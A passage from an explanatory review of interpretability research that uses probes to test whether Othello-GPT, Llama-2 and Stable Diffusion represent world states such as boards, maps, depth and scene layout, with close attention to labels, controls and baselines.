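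The similarity between the seven models' last layers seems to be weak evidence that they represent a board. The last layer comes just before the prediction, and all seven models were learning to predict the same legal moves, so their last layers would probably be similar even if none of them represented a board. The similarity does show that different architectures find similar solutions, but a probe with exact labels is better evidence that the solution involves a board.

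### Maps and timelines in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark studied what a model had learned about the real world from ordinary text. They compiled three lists of places with coordinates, and three lists of people, works and events with dates. They took the worldwide places from a database derived from Wikipedia, keeping only those whose articles had at least 5,000 views over three years. They ran each name through the model and recorded the activations at the name's last token.

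Their probe was a linear one with a penalty on large weights, a method called ridge regression. If A is a table with one row of activations per name, and Y holds the true coordinates or dates, the method chooses the W that minimises

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the total squared error on the training names. The second penalizes large weights, and λ sets how strongly. The solution has an exact formula, W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY, where I is a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The largest model, with 70 billion weights, produces 8,192 activations at each layer, so its probe has that many weights for each coordinate and could fit a good deal of noise without the penalty.

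Gurnee and Tegmark reported accuracy as R², which compares the probe's squared errors with those from always guessing the average. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means predictions no better than guessing the average. The results below are for the largest model, on names outside the training data.

| What the probe predicts | Names in the dataset | R², linear probe | R², nonlinear probe |
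|---|---|---|---|
| Location, places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| Location, places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| Location, places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Year of death, historical figures | 37,539 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Release date, songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Publication date, news headlines | 28,389 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

The nonlinear probe, with a hidden layer of 256 units, improved R² by at most 0.015 and did worse for New York. The choice of labels didn't cause a problem like the one colours had caused for Othello. Latitude, longitude and date seem to be adequate labels for what the model stores, at least for a probe that can stretch and rotate it.

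R² can make a map look more accurate than it is, because it uses squared errors. An R² of 0.911 means that typical errors are about 30% as large as those from placing every name at the average location. For New York, the figure is about 80%, so the probe recovered only a rough idea of where places are in the city. Gurnee and Tegmark had expected this, since few people write about individual schools and bridges. They also used a rank-based measure: the share of other places that the probe put closer to a place's true location than the place itself. Averaged over countries, this share was about 7% for the world map, where random guessing would give 50%.

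The model encoded location in largely the same way for different kinds of place. When Gurnee and Tegmark left a whole category, such as natural landmarks, out of the probe's training data, the average score on the rank measure worsened only from about 11% to 15%. Asking the model for a place's latitude and longitude before giving its name made little difference. Putting ten random tokens before the name reduced accuracy considerably, which is odd if the model simply uses the name to look up a location in a fixed map.

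The study's largest gap is that it reports no control with an untrained network. The Othello results show that random networks preserve a lot of information about their input, and place names contain many geographical clues. About a quarter of the raw entries worldwide had a state or province attached, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". Gurnee and Tegmark rearranged these as "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the probe would not read the activations of a state's name. But even random attention would carry some trace of "Iowa" to the end of the phrase. Without the control, we can't tell how much of the 0.911 comes from the names.

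Their comparison of Llama-2 with Pythia is a partial substitute. Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion tokens and Llama-2 on about two trillion, and Pythia's maps were clearly less accurate. This suggests that training contributes a good deal to the result, although the two families also differ in other ways. Tests with held-out countries address a separate question, whether the model stores coordinates or just which country each place is in.

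The need for a control is even clearer in a later study of spatial relations between objects. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, gave Llama-3.2 sentences such as "The cup is above the table", using 61 objects and six relations. They trained probes to predict the relation from the activations at the end of the sentence. Linear probes were right essentially 100% of the time, and nonlinear ones did no better. But the sentence contains the word "above", so a probe could succeed by detecting a trace of that word, and they report no comparison with an untrained network. A harder test would use a relation that the text implies but does not state, such as the lamp's position relative to the table when the text says that the lamp is above the cup and the cup is above the table.

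Tehenan and colleagues' evidence about geometry is more interesting. In a true map of space, the direction for "left" should be the reverse of the one for "right", and the directions for "above" and "right" should add up to a diagonal. In the full space of activations at a late layer, left and right were almost exact opposites, scoring 0.96 on a scale where 1 is exact, but above and below scored only 0.45, and in front and behind 0.11. After the activations were reduced to the few dimensions along which they varied most, all three pairs scored above 0.97. The reduction itself probably explains some of that improvement, since directions can differ in far fewer ways in two or three dimensions than in three thousand. The words "above" and "below" are also opposites in meaning, so their directions could be opposed even if the model didn't represent a particular cup and table.

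### Depth and the main object in Stable Diffusion

Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures with Stable Diffusion, each from a different prompt, and recorded the activations at every denoising step. They had to get the labels from the finished pictures. A network called TRACER outlined the most eye-catching object, and another, MiDaS, estimated the depth at every pixel. They discarded unsuitable pictures and used 246 of the remaining 617 to train the probes and 371 to test them.

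Because Stable Diffusion's activations form grids, the probe could work on one location at a time. At each cell, it took a weighted sum of up to 1,280 activations and produced either two scores, for object and background, or one number for depth. It used the same weights at every cell and then enlarged the result to the size of the picture:

object or background = softmax(enlarge(Wx))

depth = enlarge(Wx)

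Sharing the weights across locations makes this a fairly strict test. The probe could not learn on its own that the main object is usually near the middle, or that the bottom of a picture usually shows something close. It could use such facts only if the activations at each location reflected them. Sharing also explains how 246 pictures could be enough, since each supplied hundreds of labelled cells.

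For the main object, they measured success with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area shared by the label and the prediction, divided by the sum of their areas. If each covers 100 cells and they share 85, the coefficient is 0.85. The average score at the last denoising step was 0.85, while the best score in an untrained version of the network was 0.30.

For depth, they used the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and labelled depth, so lower is better. The RMSE averaged 0.47, compared with 0.95 at best for the untrained network. The depth values are relative rather than in metres, so only the comparison is informative. The layers that worked well had grids of only 16 by 16 cells, but the enlarged object outlines often followed arms and chair legs.

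The controls support the claim that training produced most of this information, but they could be stricter. A score of 0.30 for the main object is easy to beat. When Chen and colleagues shifted the outlines by 90 to 120 pixels in each direction in a later experiment, the shifted outlines still overlapped the originals with a median Dice of 0.46. The objects must therefore be large, and always guessing a big shape in the middle of the picture might well beat the untrained network. That guess would be unlikely to reach 0.85, but comparing against it would give a better idea of how much the activations contribute.

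*Geometry Without Coordinates* (2026) used an even weaker control. It trained linear probes for 3D structure on activations from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and compared them with probes trained on random numbers. On a measure similar to Dice, the probes on activations scored about 0.36 to 0.65, against 0.08 for those on random numbers. Random numbers contain no information about the picture, whereas an untrained network still transmits part of its input. The probes were also trained and tested on the same sample, so the scores indicate how easily a linear map can separate the features, not how well it would work on new scenes.

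Chen and colleagues found clearer depth information in the attention layers than in the convolutional layers. The convolutional layers improved only where the grid had shrunk to 8 by 8 cells, where a small filter can cover much of the picture. This fits Kamb and Ganguli's finding that their patch theory works much less well for a network with attention. A network probably needs information from more than the nearest few cells to place a wall behind a sofa.

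Kim, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *DAG*, had already used a nonlinear probe to read depth from a different diffusion model. They wanted to correct a generator that drew rooms with implausible geometry, so they needed the best depth estimate they could get while the picture was still noisy. Their probe was a small network that predicted the depth of each pixel from the combined activations of several layers and information about the denoising step. They trained it on pictures with known depth by minimising the absolute error.

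Chen and colleagues describe this as evidence of a complex nonlinear representation and contrast it with the simpler linear one in Stable Diffusion. The contrast may not be real, because a nonlinear probe can also read a linear code, so its success does not mean that a linear probe would have failed. Kim and colleagues chose a nonlinear probe because it suited their purpose, whereas Li and colleagues used one only after a linear probe had failed.

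### Exact labels and estimated ones

The Othello labels are always correct, because a program can replay any transcript and compute the position. A probe could therefore score 100%, and a result of 99.6% means that very little is missing. For Stable Diffusion, the depth labels come from MiDaS, which makes mistakes, and nobody knows the best attainable score. The RMSE of 0.47 combines those mistakes with errors by the probe and depths that the network did not represent clearly. If MiDaS is wrong about a mirror or a glass door, a probe that read the generator's own depth correctly would have a higher measured error.

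Estimated labels can also inflate a probe's score. MiDaS infers depth from cues in the picture, such as perspective, blur and height in the frame, and Stable Diffusion has to produce the same cues. If a generated picture shows a room with a large photograph of a corridor on one wall, MiDaS might estimate that the corridor recedes into the distance, and Stable Diffusion's activations might match, since both networks learned from ordinary images. The probe would then score well even though the wall is flat. The experiment directly shows that activations in one network predict the depth estimates of another. The most natural explanation is that Stable Diffusion represents depth, but representing only the cues that usually accompany depth would also produce some of the agreement.

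The choice of pictures also limits the results. Chen and colleagues removed about 10% of the images because they were visibly corrupted, reasoning that networks trained on natural photographs could not label them reliably. They also removed pictures without depth, such as black-and-white comics, and those in which TRACER found no main object. These decisions were sensible, but they mean the results describe pictures in which the generator had succeeded. The corrupted images might have shown whether a distorted room comes from a distorted depth map or from a good map that the network failed to draw. In Othello, researchers can label any position, including those where the model then makes an illegal move.

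The Llama-2 labels fall between these cases. The coordinates and dates came from records rather than another network, but some are imprecise. A single point represents all of the Canary Islands or Riverside County, and the death dates of some ancient figures are uncertain. These problems are small compared with the probe's errors, so they matter much less than the missing control.

Researchers can get better labels for image generators by adding noise to a picture whose geometry is already known and recording the network's activations as it removes the noise. The network then processes an existing scene instead of generating a new one. The departure from normal operation is limited, because diffusion models are trained in the same way.

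### Looking for the mine and yours of a scene

The Othello result shows that a linear probe can fail even when the network contains the information. The probe for colour had exact labels and plenty of data, but it failed because the labels described the board in different terms from those the network used. Image researchers may have made similar mistakes. If a linear probe cannot find lighting or the distance between two objects, the network may lack that information or may store it relative to something the researchers did not consider.

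Depth was a lucky choice for a linear probe because MiDaS outputs a number proportional to one divided by distance. Apparent size follows the same rule, so a person looks twice as tall at two metres as at four. Inverse distance may therefore be more useful than distance to a network that has to draw things at the right size. It also approaches zero for a far background, while distance itself can become very large. A linear probe for distance in metres might have done noticeably worse on the same activations, and a researcher could have concluded that the depth code was nonlinear.

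For scenes, the closest equivalent so far to the "mine" and "yours" labels comes from a study of viewing direction. Ding (2026), in *Beyond the Training Cameras*, rendered scenes with a red sphere and a blue sphere on a chequered floor from different camera directions. For each view, the software adjusted the camera to keep the centres of the spheres at the same two pixels, so the camera's direction affected perspective, shading and shadows, but not where the spheres appeared. The labels were exact because the scenes were computer-generated. They were also relative, giving the camera's angle with respect to the pair of spheres rather than a compass direction in the rendered world.

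Ding tested eight models without any further training. Four were diffusion models, including Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the others were networks for analysing images. For each view, Ding took the activations at the two spheres, subtracted one set from the other, and removed the average over the camera's path. The result followed a simple pattern,

change in activations ≈ W(cos α, sin α)

where α is the viewing angle and the same W applies to every scene. As the camera circles the spheres, the activations move around a loop in a flat plane. In PixArt-α, a diffusion model built on a transformer, the plane accounted for 71% of the variation in new scenes. When Ding used the activations at only one of the spheres, it accounted for 5%. A researcher who examined objects one at a time could easily have missed the pattern.

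The comparison with Othello is imperfect. This R² measures how much of the variation in activations the angle explains, whereas Gurnee and Tegmark's measures how well activations predict a location. Subtracting one sphere from the other removes what they have in common, so the angle explains a larger fraction of the variation that remains. A probe might still be able to read the angle from a single sphere whose R² is low. In Othello, by contrast, no linear probe could recover colour from ownership and turn, whichever activations it used.

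Ding also trained ordinary linear probes to predict the angle from a single picture. They were accurate to within 2 to 7 degrees, while guessing would give an average error of 90 degrees. Ding used two controls instead of an untrained network. The first, a linear probe on each model's input before the first layer, was off by 11 to 40 degrees. The second was a small network that received only measurements from the picture, such as the size of each sphere and the shape of its shadow. On new camera paths within the range of the training data, it was as accurate as the probes of the activations, with an error of about 2 degrees.

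The difference appeared when the camera moved to positions unlike any in the probe's training data. The measurement-based network's error rose to 63 degrees. The probes' errors stayed between 6 and 8.5 degrees for seven of the eight models, including 7.7 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, but reached 22 for Stable Diffusion 3. The measurement-based network is a more convincing control than an untrained network because it tests whether the activations provide more than simple measurements of the image.

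Ding cautions that any quantity that varies smoothly as a camera circles a scene will partly follow a cosine and a sine, so finding a plane in one scene is unremarkable. The notable result is that a single plane works across scenes. In PixArt-α, the plane stayed almost the same when the lighting and floor changed, and partly the same when cylinders or cubes replaced the spheres. With scanned household objects in realistic settings, no model had a shared plane. Each pair of objects had its own, so there was no common code that a probe trained on one set of objects could apply to another. The "mine and yours" code describes every square in every game of Othello, whereas the best candidate for scenes has so far worked only for simple shapes.

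## When the world state appears during computation

Researchers can train a separate probe at every layer to find where in a network a world state becomes readable. In a diffusion model, they can also do this at every denoising step. The order matters because a network can use only what it has already computed. If Othello-GPT's board state became readable only after the legal moves did, the board state could not have helped the network find those moves.

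In a language model, each position can draw on activations from earlier positions, but a diffusion model carries no activations over from one denoising step to the next. Its activations at step 5 depend only on the prompt, the step number and the current noisy picture, which in Stable Diffusion is a grid of 16,384 numbers.

### One pass through the layers

In Othello-GPT, the board state gradually becomes easier to decode over successive layers. The table shows how often Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe misclassified a square after each of the eight layers.

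| Layer | Trained on random games | Trained on expert games | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.3% | 12.8% | 25.5% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 10.3% | 25.4% |
| 3 | 4.8% | 9.5% | 25.5% |
| 4 | 3.4% | 9.4% | 25.8% |
| 5 | 2.4% | 9.8% | 26.0% |
| 6 | 1.8% | 10.5% | 26.2% |
| 7 | 1.7% | 11.4% | 26.2% |
| 8 | 4.6% | 12.4% | 26.4% |

The untrained network shows no such improvement, so the improvement must come partly from the trained layers. The errors rise again at the last layer, probably because the next calculation needs only the legal moves.

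The network almost immediately computes which squares are occupied. Nanda and colleagues found that a probe distinguished empty squares from occupied ones with 76.8% accuracy before the first attention step and 98.9% just after it. Attention copies earlier moves to the current position in the sequence, and a square that has appeared in the transcript never becomes empty again. Computing who owns each square takes more layers because it depends on which discs have been flipped.

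A computer program would find who owns each disc by replaying the game one move at a time. Othello-GPT can't do this, because a game can last sixty moves and the network has only eight layers. If it finishes the board for move 30 at layer 7, only layer 8 can use that board at move 31. It therefore has to work out each position largely from unfinished results. Cao and colleagues describe later studies that identified some of the parts of the network involved. One found a neuron in an early layer that responds to a capturing move and updates the owner of the trapped discs. Another found that the neurons that detect whether a move would trap any discs are concentrated in layers 5 and 6. This suggests that the network usually works out much of the board before it works out which moves are legal.

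Gurnee and Tegmark found that probes for location and date in Llama-2 improved steadily through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. This task is different because the model has to recognise a name, which may be split across several tokens, and recall where the place is rather than work it out from a history. Writing the names in capitals made the probes less accurate, and Gurnee and Tegmark think this is because capitals interfere with recognising the name. For headlines, the probe did better on a full stop added at the end than on the last word, perhaps because the model collects information about a sentence there. The second half of the layers could use the location or date, but the plateau doesn't show that they do.

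### Legal moves before the full board

Nanda and colleagues tested directly whether Othello-GPT computes the board before the moves. They looked for the first layer at which their linear probe got all 64 squares right. To get move probabilities at each layer, they applied the network's final calculation to that layer's activations, as if the network had stopped there. They then looked for the first layer at which the legal moves were the most probable. If a position had ten legal moves, for example, those had to be the ten most probable.

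Early in the game, the board usually appeared at an earlier layer than the moves. From about move 30, the moves sometimes appeared first, and this became more common as the game went on. In many late positions, the probe did not recover the whole board at any layer.

The strict test for the board, which requires every square to be right, could explain part of this. A probe that is right about 99.6% of squares would get a whole board right only 77% of the time if its errors were independent. Nanda and colleagues therefore tried two looser tests. One required 90% of the squares to be right, and the other required only the squares that make the legal moves possible to be right. The trend was similar in both.

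Legal moves also become much easier to find. If 30 squares are empty and 10 of them are legal moves, a random choice of 10 empty squares has about a one in 30 million chance of being right. With five empty squares and four legal moves, the chance is one in five. The first attention step identifies which squares are empty, so the network could often find the late moves with a few simple rules, such as checking what surrounds an empty square.

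Even so, the board representation still affects late moves. When Nanda and colleagues edited it after move 30, the model's predictions averaged 0.112 errors against the edited board, compared with 1.988 without the edit. They proposed that the network contains several circuits for finding legal moves, some of which don't need the full board. Alternatively, they suggested, early layers may make a quick guess that later layers refine using the board. Both explanations fit the timing, but researchers could distinguish them by disabling the board representation in late games and counting the legal moves the network still finds.

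The model also makes more mistakes late in the game. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability it gives to illegal moves rises to 7.1% at move 58. This could be because the model uses simple rules that usually work, or because it has difficulty tracking a long game. Nanda and colleagues leave open whether the network's representation of the board is less accurate late in the game because the network doesn't need an accurate one or because it can't compute one.

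These results weaken the simplest account of Othello-GPT, in which the model always computes the board first and then uses it to determine the moves. A correct representation of the board somewhere in the network is not enough to explain a correct move, although the results don't show that the board is unused.

### Layout in the first denoising steps

In Stable Diffusion, probes can detect the layout of a picture long before the picture is recognizable. Chen and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer at each of the fifteen denoising steps. The probes could outline the main object at step 2 and show the layout of a hotel room by step 5, but they improved little after that. The Dice coefficient for the main object rose from 0.84 at step 5 to 0.85 at step 15, and the depth error fell from 0.53 to 0.47.

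Chen and colleagues also decoded the noisy grid into a picture at each step and tested it with the two networks that had supplied their labels. TRACER could not find the main object in the early pictures, and MiDaS could not estimate depth until step 11. These results suggest, but do not establish, that Stable Diffusion plans a scene in its activations before any of it is present in the picture.

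However, the comparison favours the probes. Chen and colleagues trained them on activations from each step, paired with labels from the finished picture, so the step 2 probe could learn which early signs predict the final layout. TRACER and MiDaS were trained on ordinary images, so their failure shows that they can't interpret partly denoised ones, but the layout information could still be there. Any part of the layout that varies between pictures with the same prompt must be present in the noisy grid, because the network has no other source for it.

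In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) looked even earlier, at the first of fifty steps. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a list of activations into a few items from a large learned dictionary. They labelled each item with the objects that tended to appear where it was active. For 5,000 new prompts, they used the active items to predict where each object in the prompt would end up in the image.

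They scored these predictions by dividing the area where the predicted and actual shapes overlap by the total area they cover. At the first step, the score was about 0.26 in the middle of the network. Two equal-sized shapes with that score overlap over about 41% of each shape's area, so the prediction is rough. Some of that accuracy may come from the prompt alone, since skies are usually at the top of a picture and main subjects near the middle. A stricter test would keep the prompt fixed, change the starting noise, and check whether the predicted positions change along with the final ones.

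By the middle of the process, the predictions had nearly stopped improving. Edits to the activations also suggest that the layout is settled by then. Tinaz and colleagues could move an object to a chosen quarter of the picture 80% of the time when they made the edit at the first step, but only 35% at the middle step, compared with 25% expected by chance.

### The clean picture implied at every step

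There is a better picture to compare with the activations than the noisy one. At every step, a diffusion model's noise prediction implies an estimate of the finished picture. Training pictures with added noise follow the equation

x = αc + σn

where x is the noisy picture, c the clean one and n the noise. The numbers α and σ set how much of each is present, and α² + σ² = 1 in the usual version. Subtracting the noise and dividing by α gives the clean picture. The network knows x but has to predict n, so its estimate is

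estimated c = (x − σ × predicted n) / α

Suppose α is 0.6 and σ is 0.8. A cell with a clean value of 0.5 and noise of 1 has a noisy value of 1.1. If the network predicts noise of 0.9, the estimate for that cell is (1.1 − 0.72) / 0.6, or about 0.63. Early in the process α is small, which magnifies errors in the predicted noise. When α is 0.1, the resulting error in the estimate is about ten times as large.

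The estimate is blurry because the network, like the ideal denoiser, does best by averaging the clean pictures that could have produced the noisy one. If a dog is equally likely to end up on the left or the right, the estimate contains a faint dog on each side. The estimate sharpens as the noise falls.

Wang and Vastola (2023), in *Diffusion Models Generate Images Like Painters*, decoded these estimates from Stable Diffusion. They report a rough outline "as early as the first time step", even though it is not yet visible in the noisy picture. For a portrait of an aristocrat, a generic face appeared first, followed by blobs for the hair and body. The blob above the face later became a hat.

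Tinaz and colleagues disagree about the first step. They found no visual clues to the final scene in the estimate, although they could already predict some of the layout from the activations. The prompts may explain the difference. Portraits have similar layouts, so their average still looks like a face, and a model could produce that average from the prompt alone. Tinaz and colleagues' example showed several men walking on dirt with palm trees behind them. The men and trees could be almost anywhere, so the average would have little visible shape. But Tinaz and colleagues judged the estimate by eye, and a trained network might find faint traces of the layout that a person would miss.

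There is evidence that a trained network can use these estimates early. In *Hallucination Early Detection in Diffusion Models*, Betti, Baraldi and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict when Stable Diffusion would leave out an object in the prompt, so that they could stop those runs early. The network used the clean-picture estimate, the object's name and an attention map linking that name to regions of the picture. At step 5 of 50, it caught about half of the failures and wrongly stopped about 10% of the successes. At step 25, it caught 77% and wrongly stopped about 7%. The attention maps probably contributed, so the result doesn't measure how useful the estimate is by itself.

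Betti and colleagues also observed that, with simple prompts, the decoded estimate showed the whole final picture by step 16 of 50, about a third of the way through. Chen and colleagues' probes' performance levelled off at a similar point, step 5 of 15. The match is approximate because the two studies may have removed noise at different rates, but it suggests that by the time the probes worked well, the layout was already visible in the picture implied by the network's own output.

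A serious objection to treating early layout as evidence of a scene model is that the probes may be reading the layout from the model's blurry estimate of the clean picture. The activations have to produce a noise prediction, which together with the noisy picture determines that estimate, so the later layers must carry information about it. A light blob against a dark background might be enough to find the main object. Depth is harder, but even a badly blurred room shows roughly where the floor and walls are.

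Running MiDaS on the clean estimates would be fairer than running it on the noisy pictures, but it wouldn't settle the question. MiDaS was trained on ordinary images, in which blur is a clue to distance, so blur in an estimate could make its depth predictions less accurate. It would be better to train a network to predict the final depth map from the estimates at each step. The network would need the whole estimate as input, because each cell has only four numbers, while Chen and colleagues' probe had up to 1,280 activations at each location.

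### Layout from noise and pixel correlations

Some of the layout is predictable before the first denoising step. *The Crystal Ball Hypothesis in diffusion models* (Ban and Wang, 2024) describes a detector trained on starting noise labelled with where objects later appeared. The detector found small patches of unusual noise that tend to produce objects. When Ban and Wang copied these patches into different noise, objects appeared in the chosen areas, even with other prompts. A probe at the first denoising step might therefore succeed partly because the activations still contain traces of these patches. A probe trained directly on the starting noise would show how much of that success the patches explain.

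Wang and Vastola also showed why layout comes before detail. They used a simplified model that knows only the average training picture and how pairs of pixel values vary together. From these it finds a set of patterns, such as a light top with a dark bottom, and measures how much each one varies between pictures. The finished picture is then approximately

average + sum of (√λ × match with starting noise × pattern)

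where λ is the variance of each pattern. A pattern begins to show in the clean estimate when α is about 1/√(1 + λ). A broad pattern with a variance of 9 appears when α reaches about 0.32, while a fine one with a variance of 0.25 has to wait until α is about 0.89. Large areas of light and dark vary most in natural images, so they appear first.

This simple model predicted the early steps of small image generators well, and much of the final layout. For generators of handwritten digits and small photographs, Wang and Vastola could replace the first 40% of the steps with their formula and get nearly the same pictures. For larger pictures of faces, replacing more than 20% caused visible distortions. They could not test the formula on Stable Diffusion in the same way, because they didn't have the average and variation of the pictures that fit a given prompt.

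The formula contains only correlations among pixels, which are surface statistics. So, at least in small generators, the broad layout can appear first without any representation of objects or depth. The early results in Stable Diffusion show that the probes do not need a finished picture. But to support a scene model, the activations would have to reveal something about the final scene that a well-trained network could not find in the starting noise or the clean estimate. One test would be to predict from the activations which of two overlapping objects will end up in front while the estimate still shows them as a single blur.

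## Checking whether the structure was already in the data

A probe may succeed because it learned the answer from its own training labels, or because the answer was easy to extract from the network's input. Comparisons with untrained networks partly address both possibilities, but they are a weak test for a network trained on ordinary text or photographs. Such a network could easily beat an untrained one by learning which words or colours tend to occur together, without representing anything like a map or a scene.

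### Labels that only the probe could learn

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They studied probes that predicted each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they created a control task with the same words and the same 45 labels, but assigned a label to each word at random. Every occurrence of "dog" might count as an adverb, for example. A language model has no reason to represent these labels, so a probe should get them right only by memorising which label goes with which word. The gap between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

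selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, and the gap between the two, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The hidden layer therefore added 0.1 points on the real parts of speech and more than 21 points on the random labels. When Hewitt and Liang cut the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, selectivity rose to 16.6 points and accuracy on the real parts of speech hardly changed.

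Accuracy on random labels is an imperfect measure of how much a probe learns by itself. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a different type of probe scored 74.48% on random labels, although other tests in the study suggested that it learned very little by itself. If the activations make each word easy to identify, they already supply most of what the probe needs for the random-label task. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead proposes measuring how compactly one can describe the labels with the help of the activations.

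Control tasks need adapting before they are useful for world models. Gurnee and Tegmark tested their Llama-2 probes on names that were not in the probes' training data. If a control gave every place a random location, the training names would provide no information about the test names. Any probe would fail on that control, so selectivity would look excellent whatever the activations contained. A useful control has to preserve the regularities that a probe might exploit. *Refit the Probe* (2026) does this for small networks that track a changing state, by giving each sequence the complete series of labels from another sequence. The control probes did no better than guessing from the position in the sequence, while the real probes scored between 0.938 and 1. The equivalent in Othello would be to pair each game with the boards from a different game. A probe could then learn only what boards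 usually look like after a given number of moves, and Nanda and colleagues' baseline of 61.8% already shows how accurate such a probe would be.

### When a world model counts as learned or emergent

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg set two conditions that exclude trivial world models. Let x be the network's input, z its activations, y its output and g the probe, so that g(z) is the world state that the probe reads out. The world model is learned if no equally simple function h of the input gives the same result:

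h(x) = g(z)

It is emergent if no equally simple function of the output does:

h(y) = g(z)

If the probe is linear, for example, h must be linear too. The second condition excludes cases in which the task is to output the world state. If a network's task is to rate the sentiment of a review, we would expect to find sentiment in its activations.

The first condition excludes more than one might expect. Suppose a network receives a pendulum's angle at regular intervals and has to predict the next one, and a probe finds the pendulum's speed in the activations. Speed never appears in the data, but subtracting one angle from the next gives roughly the speed. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg cite a theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens that generalises the point. If n numbers describe the state of a smoothly changing system, 2n + 1 successive measurements of a single quantity are usually enough to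 reconstruct that state. A network that had only kept its recent inputs could therefore seem to have discovered a hidden system.

Othello-GPT's board representation easily meets the first condition. Whether a move flips a disc depends on where the other discs are, and a weighted sum of the moves cannot express such a rule because it adds each move's contribution separately. Probes of untrained networks therefore did far worse than probes of the trained one.

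The board should also meet the second condition. When only one square is empty and a disc can go there, the ideal output is the same whatever the other 63 squares contain. Othello-GPT's actual scores might vary slightly with the rest of the board, and a probe trained on the 60 output scores would show how much.

Llama-2 is harder to classify. It isn't explicitly trained to predict latitudes, so its map seems to fit the intent of the definition of emergence. But the word after a city's name is often its country's name, and the largest model outputs 32,000 scores, one for each token. Apart from a rescaling, these scores are weighted sums of 8,192 activations. Because there are so many more scores than activations, this step normally loses no information, so a linear function of the scores could recover whatever a linear probe can read at the last layer. If probes can still read locations at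 that layer, the map probably isn't emergent under a literal reading of the definition.

The more important question is whether Llama-2 learned its map. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out that counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of geography. They say more work is needed before Gurnee and Tegmark's result can be called a learned world model.

### Maps from word vectors

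A static word embedding gives each word one fixed list of numbers, or vector, based on which words occur near it in text. "Lyon" and "Marseille" have similar vectors partly because both often appear near "French". In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) repeated part of Gurnee and Tegmark's analysis with static vectors in place of Llama-2's activations. Barenholtz used the same names, type of probe and division into training and test data, and averaged the word vectors for names with several words.

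Three standard sets of vectors gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for places worldwide and 0.42 to 0.57 for historical figures' year of death. So about half of the variation can be predicted without any network processing the name.

Averaged vectors do badly when the words in a name reveal little about the place. Barenholtz therefore tried a second baseline, Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate vector for each Wikipedia article, computed from the words around links to the article and from the articles connected to it by links. The vectors are still fixed, but each represents one specific place or person. The table covers the 5,984 test places that have such a vector, except for the last row, which covers a slightly larger set.

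| Source of the prediction | R², latitude and longitude | Correlation within countries | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors, averaged | 0.48, 0.55 | 0.07, 0.05 | 3,480 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec article vectors | 0.79, 0.79 | 0.25, 0.11 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion weights | 0.77, 0.81 | 0.21, 0.13 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2, 7 billion weights | 0.89, 0.90 | 0.36, 0.24 | 758 km |
| The true country and nothing else | 0.96, 0.97 | none | not given |

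The correlation column measures how well a probe orders places within a country, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Article vectors matched Pythia on R², even though Pythia's typical error was half as large. R² squares the errors, so a few places put on the wrong continent can cancel out greater precision elsewhere. For year of death, the article vectors scored 0.80 and Llama-2 scored 0.82, which is too small a difference to separate them.

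Barenholtz looked for the words whose vectors were most similar to those of place names in each direction, to find out what a probe might be using. Eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and western places to American universities such as Purdue. Southern places were closer to "dengue" and "Madagascar". Together, these words can indicate roughly where a place is, though none of them gives a coordinate.

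The same thing happened with claims about inner states. Averaged word vectors scored 0.85 to 0.88 at distinguishing descriptions of pain from matched control sentences, compared with 0.91 to 1 for 25 language models and 0.5 for chance. They also picked the right emotion out of twelve for 41% to 51% of short stories. The stories never named the emotion, but a story about grief can avoid the word "grief" and still contain the words that usually accompany it.

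Controls that guard only against chance would miss this problem. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) ordered texts by date along an axis running from early examples to late ones. To help rule out chance, they also built axes from randomly chosen examples, which should produce no consistent order. But presidential speeches from 1991 and 2015 mention different wars and people, so averaged word vectors might put them in order too.

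### How country membership alone produces a high score

The last row of the table shows that a very high R² doesn't require a map. Suppose three countries lie in a row from west to east, with two cities in each. The cities' longitudes are 0° and 20°, 50° and 70°, and 100° and 120°. The average is 60°, and always guessing it gives squared errors that add up to 10,600. A probe that knows only the countries guesses the middle of each one: 10°, 60° and 110°. It is wrong by 10° for every city, so its squared errors add up to 600:

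R² = 1 − 600 / 10,600 ≈ 0.94

This probe's predictions don't indicate which of the two cities in each country is further east. Even a probe that swapped the two cities in every country would score 0.77. Real countries are mostly small compared with the distances between them, so using only each city's true country gives a score of 0.96 or 0.97.

Gurnee and Tegmark raised this problem themselves. Suppose a network has one activation for each country, equal to 1 for places in that country and 0 for all others. With a, b and c as the activations for the three countries, a linear probe could use

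longitude = 10a + 60b + 110c

The numbers 10, 60 and 110 are weights that the probe learned from its labels. The network would represent which country a city belongs to, but not necessarily where any country is.

Leaving a country out of the probe's training data helps distinguish the two possibilities. If the third country is missing, c is always 0 during training, so the probe cannot learn that c's weight should be 110. If the network had a real map, the probe would be able to place the missing country using what it had learned from the others.

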